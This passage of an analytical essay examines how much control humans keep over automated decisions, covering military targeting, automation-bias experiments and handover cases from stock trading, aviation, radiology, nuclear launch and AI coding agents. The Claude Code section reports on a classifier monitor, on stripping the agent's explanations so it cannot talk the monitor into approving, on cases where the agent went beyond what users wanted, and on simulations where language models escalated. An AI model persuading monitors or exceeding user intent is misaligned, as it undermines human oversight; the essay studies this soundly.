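In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which is mainly about nuclear risk, Michael Horowitz (2026) accepts that fear of a very fast defeat could push leaders to loosen their control in advance. But he thinks many warnings assume that states will behave oddly, since leaders usually want to control escalation themselves and avoid commitments that limit their options. Faster software could even give them more time to think, for example by detecting a launch two minutes sooner. Horowitz concludes that both sides have good arguments and that there is too little evidence to decide between them.

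The trading analogy may also exaggerate the danger, because trading programs have permission to trade all day, whereas an army can keep its swarms from firing until a war has begun. This restriction would do more to prevent an accidental war than to prevent accidental escalation during a war. And commanders may lift it in a tense crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous.

Software that only advises could also contribute to escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models played national leaders. In one experiment, all five models showed some escalation, though they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones. These results are weak evidence about what a real commander would do with a current system's advice, because the models are now several generations old and had no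 human staff to argue with them.

### Why commanders might refuse

Commanders also have military reasons to keep people involved. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies friendly troops may attack them before anyone can stop it. Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban, acknowledge that this risk encourages armed forces to keep humans as a safeguard. Horowitz adds that militaries want weapons that work, test them strictly and like full control of them, especially the most destructive ones. Systems that contain AI are difficult to test, which has been a major obstacle to their adoption in the US military.

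An officer may also have to answer for what a weapon does, because a court martial can try her but not the software. She may be reluctant to take responsibility for an attack she couldn't predict, but this deters her from handing over the decision only if she expects to be held to account. In the Minab case, a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but its report isn't binding.

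These reasons for caution are strongest where mistakes hurt the army that makes them. If a commander's missile defences shoot down her own pilots, she will hear about it within hours, and her superiors will demand changes, as the Defense Science Board did. If her staff's software puts a school on a target list, the dead are on the other side, and she may learn of them late or not at all. So fear of hitting friendly forces gives an army good reason to supervise a swarm but much less reason to slow down target selection, where most of the reported handover in Gaza and Iran took place.

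Supporters of autonomy argue that it could spare civilians. Tired, frightened or angry soldiers make mistakes that kill people. A machine does not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until the target was confirmed. Accurate software could also have compared old and new images of every site on the Minab list, which no staff could have done in the time available. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that check for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the tools had already detected some anomalies.

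The results so far don't show that AI has protected civilians. The Red Cross argues that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. This evidence doesn't rule out better results from systems designed to protect civilians. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for protective features and so don't get them. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

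### What outsiders can learn about a single strike

More than 120 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. By late November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its investigation. The Pentagon and Palantir had also both declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven was performing in the war.

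An officer can truthfully say she verified a target whether she spent an hour comparing satellite images or only glanced at a summary, though the glance is a weaker check. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know what was on the screen, how long it was there, what else the officer could consult and whether she had refused similar proposals before. Armed forces may keep such records, but they seldom publish them.

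Dividing a day's working hours by 1,000 strikes doesn't give the time spent on each, because staff may have prepared many of the targets years earlier, and nobody outside the military knows how many people took part. Fragments at Minab showed that the missile was an American Tomahawk, but not who had read the file. In Ukraine, a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may look identical from the outside, since the difference can be a single software setting.

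Investigators also hear mainly about attacks that went badly wrong. Without comparable records of other strikes, they can't tell whether the people who approved those attacks were unusually careless or were following their usual routine.

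## How much does a human with the final say decide?

Outsiders can rarely find out how carefully an officer checked a proposal before approving it. Researchers can get closer in a laboratory by planting a bad recommendation, putting the evidence against it on the same screen, and counting how many people follow it anyway.

### Silent alarms and false ones

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a computer aid that prompted them to press the right button. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the map and gauges were always right.

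Each student faced 100 events. On 88 of them the aid gave a correct prompt. On six it gave no prompt, although the map or gauges called for a response, and on another six it gave a prompt that the map or gauges contradicted. Missing a problem because the machine gave no warning is called an omission error, and following a machine's wrong instruction is a commission error. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives the average scores:

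| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a false prompt | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The students without the aid saw no prompts at all. The "about 6" is what their total implies.)

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events for which it gave no prompt, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its false prompts. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

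The students without the aid did better only on the events where the aid failed, though the published abstract says simply that they did better. Over all 100 events, the aid produced five more correct responses, gaining about 11 on the ordinary events and losing about six on the others. It therefore did more harm than good only if a mistake on a failure event was at least 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary mistake, which might well be true in a cockpit.

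The students followed the aid even though they underrated it, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility followed more of its false prompts (a correlation of 0.66), though some of them may have been making excuses afterwards.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators. Almost all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So an officer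 who sincerely says she would never approve a strike on the software's output alone may still do it.

### Why experience doesn't cure it

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and concludes that the effect occurs in experts as well as beginners, and that neither practice nor instructions prevent it. It attributes the effect mainly to attention. People monitor a machine badly when they have other work to do at the same time, because the machine usually runs without their help and they attend to the other work instead.

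People may even learn from experience to check less. Suppose an officer sees 20 proposals a day from software that is wrong about one proposal in 1,000. She will see a bad one about once every 50 working days. On the other 49 days, skipping the check saves time and does no harm, and if she misses the bad proposal, she may never find out.

Evidence from medicine also suggests that expertise only partly protects people from being misled by software. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from software made radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately, although the less experienced were more likely to follow the suggestions.

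Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. (The co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve, to simulate a real co-pilot's other duties.) Telling students that they must verify every prompt didn't help significantly, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each prompt on the screen. But students who had learned about omission and commission errors followed 2.6 of the six false prompts on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. This training had no effect on omission errors, but it can reduce commission errors, so Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion is a little too strong for commission errors.

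The form of the advice may matter too. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that in his own experiments, people tended to rely on AI more over time when it gave them direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. They were also worse at noticing even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance. His article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its strength. According to a Stanford HAI analysis he cites, explanations reduce over-reliance if checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check.

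### Friend or enemy?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples were urban. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

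In each test round, the participant gave her own answer first. A supposed team member then usually recommended an answer, and she could keep hers or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and whether the recommendation was correct. These variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, the participant received no advice and could not change her answer.

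Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Because the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, it should have contradicted a participant's first answer about half the time. People therefore changed their answers in about 46 per cent of disagreements, assuming that few of them changed an answer the adviser agreed with.

People's reliance on the AI rose and then fell as their background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured that background by combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how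 much they understand. On this view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot judge better when to rely on it.

The curve is real but shallow, and its upper end is based on only the 25 participants who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. Skill had an effect of about the same size. People who failed every practice round changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores.

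### The same task at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

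The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages appear to be out of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct. In the study's statistical model, the chance of following wrong advice was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants officers to keep the final say. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets' training explains it, but say they can't prove this. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against the civilians' 52 per cent. The result held after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI, although none of those factors predicted errors by itself. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people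 had used a chatbot.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, whereas the civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. An officer who relies on a vendor's test results in the same way could be misled if those results are false.

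The study also reports that cadets and civilians "rejected" correct AI advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent, but the number of rounds suggests that these figures include people whose first answer was already correct and who had nothing to change. A rough comparison of good and bad changes is more informative. If half the advice was correct, as the design implies, civilians changed a right answer to a wrong one 143 times after AI advice, and a wrong answer to a right one about 80 times. For cadets, the figures were 20 and about 30. The cadet numbers are small, but they suggest that some people can take advice selectively enough to benefit from an adviser that is wrong half the time.

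### When people refuse good advice

Rejecting a machine's advice can be as deadly as following it. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

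In 2018 the same researchers reported a way to weaken the effect. People chose an imperfect model much more often if they could adjust its forecasts, and they were nearly as happy with permission to make small changes as large ones. This is useful to a company that wants its staff to use a good model, but rather worrying for anyone who wants people to keep effective authority. A reviewer may feel in charge once she can change a number slightly, even though the model's forecast still determines nearly all of the result.

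Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it "algorithm appreciation". People moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. National security experts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

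These findings conflict less than their names suggest, because the participants were in different situations. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail, while Logg's had not. Skitka's were too busy to check every prompt, so some may have followed the aid without forming a view of its quality. People's confidence in their own ability also matters, as the practice scores in the aircraft task show.

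The same officer could go through all these stages. In her first week, she relies on software that has passed its tests. Then it proposes a strike on a bakery, she catches the mistake, and for a month she refuses good proposals along with bad ones. After a quiet year, she has stopped checking the proposals closely. Her average approval rate over the whole period would not show these changes.

It probably also matters whether people see the advice before or after they decide. In the aircraft task, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. An officer with a decision-support system usually sees the system's proposal first, and may never form an independent view.

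### Are two judges better than one?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 300 results from more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, a human and an AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Many people expect the pair to do better than either alone, since each can catch the other's mistakes.

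The average difference between the combination and the better party alone was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), measured in Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. If the better party alone averaged 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, the combination would average about 77.7, a small loss where most people would have predicted a gain.

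The comparison is demanding because the combination has to beat whichever of the two is better alone. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 per cent of cases, an AI in 90 per cent, and the doctor using the AI in 85 per cent. The combination counts as a loss because it does worse than the AI, even though it does much better than the doctor. A hospital that doesn't yet know whether the doctor or the AI is better might reasonably choose the combination.

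Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining a human with an AI improved performance when the human was the better of the two, and worsened it when the AI was better. Presumably, a person who is better at the task can more often tell when to overrule the AI. This is bad news for human review in the long run, because AI systems are improving and will become better than the reviewer at many tasks.

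### A thousand recommendations

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 10 of the wrong ones but also overturns 28 good ones. Her review raises the number of errors from 50 to 68 (50 − 10 + 28).

She isn't an especially bad reviewer. She catches 20 per cent of the errors and overturns only 2.9 per cent of the good recommendations. But there are 19 good recommendations for every bad one, so she has many more opportunities to do harm. To break even, she would have to be 19 times as likely to overturn a bad recommendation as a good one, and she is about seven times as likely. If she keeps the same habits while the software improves, the results look like this:

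| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | She catches | She wrongly overturns | Final errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 40 | 24 | 184 |
| 50 | 10 | 28 | 68 |
| 10 | 2 | 29 | 37 |

She reduces the number of errors as long as the software is wrong more than about 13 per cent of the time. Below that she adds to them, and when only 10 recommendations are wrong she nearly quadruples them. (In practice she might overturn fewer as she came to trust the software, but then she would probably catch fewer as well.)

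An organisation that kept good records would find it hard to justify keeping her. It pays her a salary, she slows everything down, and 28 of her 38 interventions were mistakes. A manager who removed her could truthfully say that he had cut errors by a quarter. He could be careful and value human judgement, and he might have opposed automation until he saw the figures.

These figures don't account for how much harm each error does, though. If a wrong approval does harm *A* and a wrong refusal does harm *B*, the reviewer prevents 10*A* of harm and causes 28*B*. Leaving her salary aside, she is worth keeping if *A* is more than 2.8 times *B*. If she wrongly refuses a strike on a launcher, the military may be able to try again tomorrow, but if she wrongly approves a strike on a school, children die. She is then worth keeping even if she refuses hundreds of good proposals to catch one bad one.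 In missile defence, a wrong refusal can let a missile sink the ship, so the same calculation may favour leaving the system in automatic mode.

How much harm she prevents also depends on which 10 errors she catches. If they are the absurd ones, such as a strike on her own headquarters, she may prevent most of the harm while catching only a fifth of the errors. If they are small coordinate errors that the missile would have corrected anyway, she prevents almost none.

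Another reason to keep her is that software tends to repeat its errors. Ten bad proposals may all come from one outdated map. If she reports the first, engineers can correct the map and prevent hundreds more, a benefit that isn't included in a count of 1,000 recommendations. She also protects against the software becoming less accurate. If the enemy changes its camouflage and the software's error rate jumps from 5 to 20 per cent, she goes from doing harm to doing good, provided she is still paying attention.

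Mary Cummings writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that full automation often works best for rigid tasks that need no flexibility and have a low chance of system failure. She contrasts these with decisions in changing environments, where outside factors are harder to anticipate. By that standard, a human reviewer is easier to justify for choosing targets in a city than for sorting parcels, even if the reviewer's measured error rate is the same in both.

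### What the experiments leave out

Nobody in these experiments could kill anyone. The West Point cadets received 0.1 per cent of their course points for taking part, and the pilots who shut down the engine knew that they were in a simulator. Real stakes might make people check more carefully. But real decisions might also involve fear, fatigue and an impatient commander, which could make an officer more likely to accept the proposal. Researchers can't ethically put lives at risk to find out.

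The systems in these experiments also failed far more often than an army would knowingly accept in targeting software. The aid in Skitka's study failed on 12 events in 100, and the advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If that is right, the laboratory results may understate the problem with good software. The experiments were also short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the whole survey, so their results can't show how they would review proposals after a year of routine.

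The time per decision is closer to some accounts of real practice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, and reviewers of Lavender's lists reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name. Kahn and colleagues, however, think the early reports of such brief checks were probably wrong. The tasks also differ, because participants had to recognise a shape, while an intelligence officer may have to judge who a person is from fragmentary and inconclusive evidence.

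The aircraft task couldn't measure omission errors, because participants always received advice before they could change their answers. If officials described them correctly, the staff who expected Maven to flag the outdated record of the school in Minab made an omission error. So the cadets' good results don't show that the cadets would have checked the record themselves.

An officer who refuses a strike can usually approve it later, but she can't take back an approval once the missile has hit. For the students and cadets, calling a friendly aircraft an enemy had no worse consequences than calling an enemy aircraft friendly. A careful officer might demand more evidence before approving a strike, though one whose superiors count only the targets she fails to strike might demand less.

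## Where have people handed decisions over, and where have they refused?

Programmers, stockbrokers and AI companies have let software take over decisions that people used to make, while airlines, hospitals and nuclear powers have mostly kept people in charge. These choices may depend partly on how much faster the software is, how soon anyone notices a mistake, who bears the consequences, what rivals are doing, and how easily people can take back control.

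### Claude Code's approval prompts

Claude Code is a program in which Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model, writes and runs software on a user's computer. How people hand decisions over to it is unusually well documented, but almost all the data comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and gains if people trust it to run unattended.

At first, Claude Code asked for approval before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as a safe default, but one that kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Users could switch the prompts off, and many did. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the program run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

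Experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. But experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns alone. The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect who kept using the program, since people who distrusted it may have given it up long before their 750th session.

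In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a second AI model, called a classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that harmless steps, such as reading a file, skip the check. For other steps, the classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed action, but Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that Claude can't talk the classifier into approving. A quick first check blocks 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions, and a slower second check of those blocked actions reduces the figure to 0.4 per cent.

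Auto mode's classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but mislabelled the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic said that auto mode should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) justifies the change by reporting that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users had stopped reading them. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. Users can check a plan against what they want, whereas a permission prompt may require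 them to judge a line of code they didn't write, after answering dozens of other prompts that day.

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm, gave them coding work and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous one. (Approving it had no effect.) The classifier judged the same commands. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

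| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Using both would have caught 89.6 per cent, so the human check would have added almost nothing. The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is broadly consistent with research on automation bias.

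The testers had little reason to be careful, though, because they were working in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs. A programmer guarding her own company's database might do much better. Anthropic also chose the commands, and its classifier did somewhat worse on the 52 real cases than on these. The company's figures from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But nobody assigned users to the modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

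The new default removed a human check for only some users. By June, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with all permission checks bypassed, and 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed them or told the program to stop asking about a type of command. Auto mode could bring a check back for these users, but it took one away from those who had been reading every prompt, unless they changed the setting. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans.

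The case includes all three kinds of handover. Users got into the habit of approving, some switched the prompts off, and then the company changed the default. Before that change, though, users still made many of the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions, the last of them in April, and attributed about 70 per cent of planning decisions to the user but only 20 per cent of decisions about how to carry out the plan.

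### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stockbrokers handed over a faster kind of decision long before language models existed. A broker's software splits a customer's order into smaller ones and decides where to send them, without anyone approving each one. Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, used a program of this kind, which followed fixed rules and did not learn.

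*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US market regulator, traces how the program failed. Knight stopped using one of the program's functions in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that this function relied on to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function. When orders with that switch set reached the eighth server on 1 August, the old function started and kept buying and selling because it couldn't detect that the orders were complete.

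In 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. It lost over $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

People supervised the system throughout and could step in. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw unwanted shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their screen didn't show the limit, had no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers tried to repair the program while it was still trading, but they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so the old function started running there too. Knight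 had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent this. It bore the trading loss itself, and the SEC (2013) imposed a penalty of $12 million, less than 3 per cent of that loss. But Knight's managers hadn't imagined such a failure, so liability couldn't make the firm guard against it. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking automatic controls, such as one comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. It didn't ask for a person to approve each order, which would have been impossible at 1,500 trades a second.

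### Research that Claude "leads"

AI companies are also handing over some of the work of building AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale of 0 to 5 from the research organisation Epoch AI, and means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 the AI works with no human in the loop, and Claude hadn't reached that level in any of the work measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that senior staff still choose which problems to work on.

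The supervision is mostly automated. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August, and they made over a billion decisions that month. A monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. Researchers also look at what their own agents produce. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the slowest step in producing Anthropic's software, and that is when a company gains most by removing it.

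Outsiders can't easily check these figures. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it didn't adequately support its claims about automated research, partly because those claims relied on a small staff survey. The September figures come from work records, so that criticism doesn't directly apply to them, but the records are Anthropic's own and its models did the rating.

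### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would make tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. Governments rarely give software even formal authority, so it would be a striking handover if Diella did award contracts.

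Diella probably received little authority of either kind. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and opposition politicians argued that the constitution allows only human ministers. The government didn't explain what human oversight Diella would have. To find out whether it has effective authority, someone would have to compare its scores with the contracts officials signed, especially where the two didn't match.

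Even if Diella really chose the winners of tenders, power might stay with the people who write its scoring rules and enter the bids. In December 2025, Albanian prosecutors investigating rigged tenders had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest. The allegations concerned people, and giving a chatbot the title of minister doesn't prevent the staff who run it from interfering with a tender.

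### Nuclear launch

Governments have been much more reluctant to let machines start a nuclear war. The best-known incident supporting their caution happened on the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm because he doubted that an American attack would begin with only five missiles, the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

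Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have dismissed the warning too, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war. But in practice he controlled what they heard. He used knowledge the software lacked about how a real attack would probably look. An officer who trusted the system more could have passed the warning on, with every human step in the procedure still in place.

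The Soviet Union partly automated its system for nuclear retaliation. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but rejected it. They adopted Perimeter, which went into service in 1985 and which leaders could activate in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, the power to retaliate passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. In this account, the system helped determine who could decide whether to retaliate, but people still made the decision. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

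Perimeter may even have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who fears that a first strike will kill him and destroy his chain of command has a reason to fire on the first warning. If he trusts that someone will be able to retaliate afterwards, he can wait to see whether the warning is false. Missile submarines, which are hard to find, give the same reassurance without any automatic mechanism. This is probably an important reason nuclear powers have refused to automate the launch decision. Once a country's weapons can survive an attack, it gains little by firing a few minutes sooner, and a mistake could kill millions of people on both sides.

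In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement isn't binding, and it doesn't cover the software that detects an attack or recommends a response. The following month the US Congress passed a defence act that makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This provision has no expiry date, so it carried over into 2026, but a statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred federal spending on launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but Congress didn't pass it.

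### Airline pilots

Airlines let an autopilot fly the plane for most of a normal flight, and it can land the plane on suitably equipped runways. US rules still require at least two pilots on an airliner, and they can take over from the autopilot.

Some manufacturers and airlines have wanted to go further by letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. The European Union's aviation regulator commissioned a study of the idea and reported in 2025 that nobody could yet show it would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The regulator put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a person, whereas in software companies the people who want to keep a human involved usually have to make the case.

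Removing a pilot saves wages but doesn't make the plane arrive sooner. The same two-pilot rule binds competing airlines, so none of them loses business by paying for a second pilot. Without the rule, they could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, each cutting its crews because the others might. Crashes are also public, and independent investigators publish their causes, so an airline can't easily hide it when a smaller crew contributes to one.

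Pilots can be dangerous themselves. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Supporters of automation can argue that software should have been able to overrule him, though defenders of the two-pilot rule can reply that a second person in the cockpit might have stopped him. Pilots' unions, which campaign for the rule, also have jobs to protect, but that doesn't make their safety arguments wrong.

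### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record number of places that year, although regulators had by then cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. Hinton told the *New York Times*, also in 2025, that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images.

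Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes talking to other doctors, choosing the right scan and carrying out procedures. Many software products detect one condition in one type of scan, and some do worse on patients from a different hospital. When a radiologist signs a report, a patient knows whom to sue, but if software issues it alone, the hospital or the software's maker has to accept the legal risk. A missed tumour may also go unnoticed for years, so a hospital can't learn quickly whether the software is safe to use without a radiologist.

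Doctors have handed over part of the work where they could measure the results. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, which reported its first results in 2023, software sorted the images by risk. Two radiologists still read the high-risk ones, but for the rest, which were most of them, the software replaced the second radiologist. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and they found at least as many cancers as with the usual method.

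Medicine also has an example of a complete handover. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker accepted liability for the system's errors, which removed one of the main obstacles to the handover. The system tests only for this disease, and patients who test positive go to a specialist, so many of its mistakes are discovered.

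### Comparing the cases

The entries in this table are rough judgements:

| Decision | Gain from speed | When mistakes show | Who pays | What rivals do | Taking it back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running code | High | Often within minutes, through tests | Mostly the user | Offer similar agents | Change a setting |
| Routing share orders | Very high | Within minutes | Mostly the broker | Automate too | Very hard, since people are too slow |
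| Doing AI research | High | Perhaps only in a later model | The company, possibly the public | Race each other | Possible, but costly |
| Flying airliners | Low, mainly saves wages | At once, in public | Airline and passengers | Follow the same crew rules | Slow, since pilots need training |
| Reading scans | Moderate | Often months or years later | Patient, doctor and hospital | Put little pressure on hospitals | Slow, once doctors have left |
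| Launching nuclear weapons | Low if they can survive an attack | At once, but too late | Potentially everyone | Watch each other closely | Impossible after launch |

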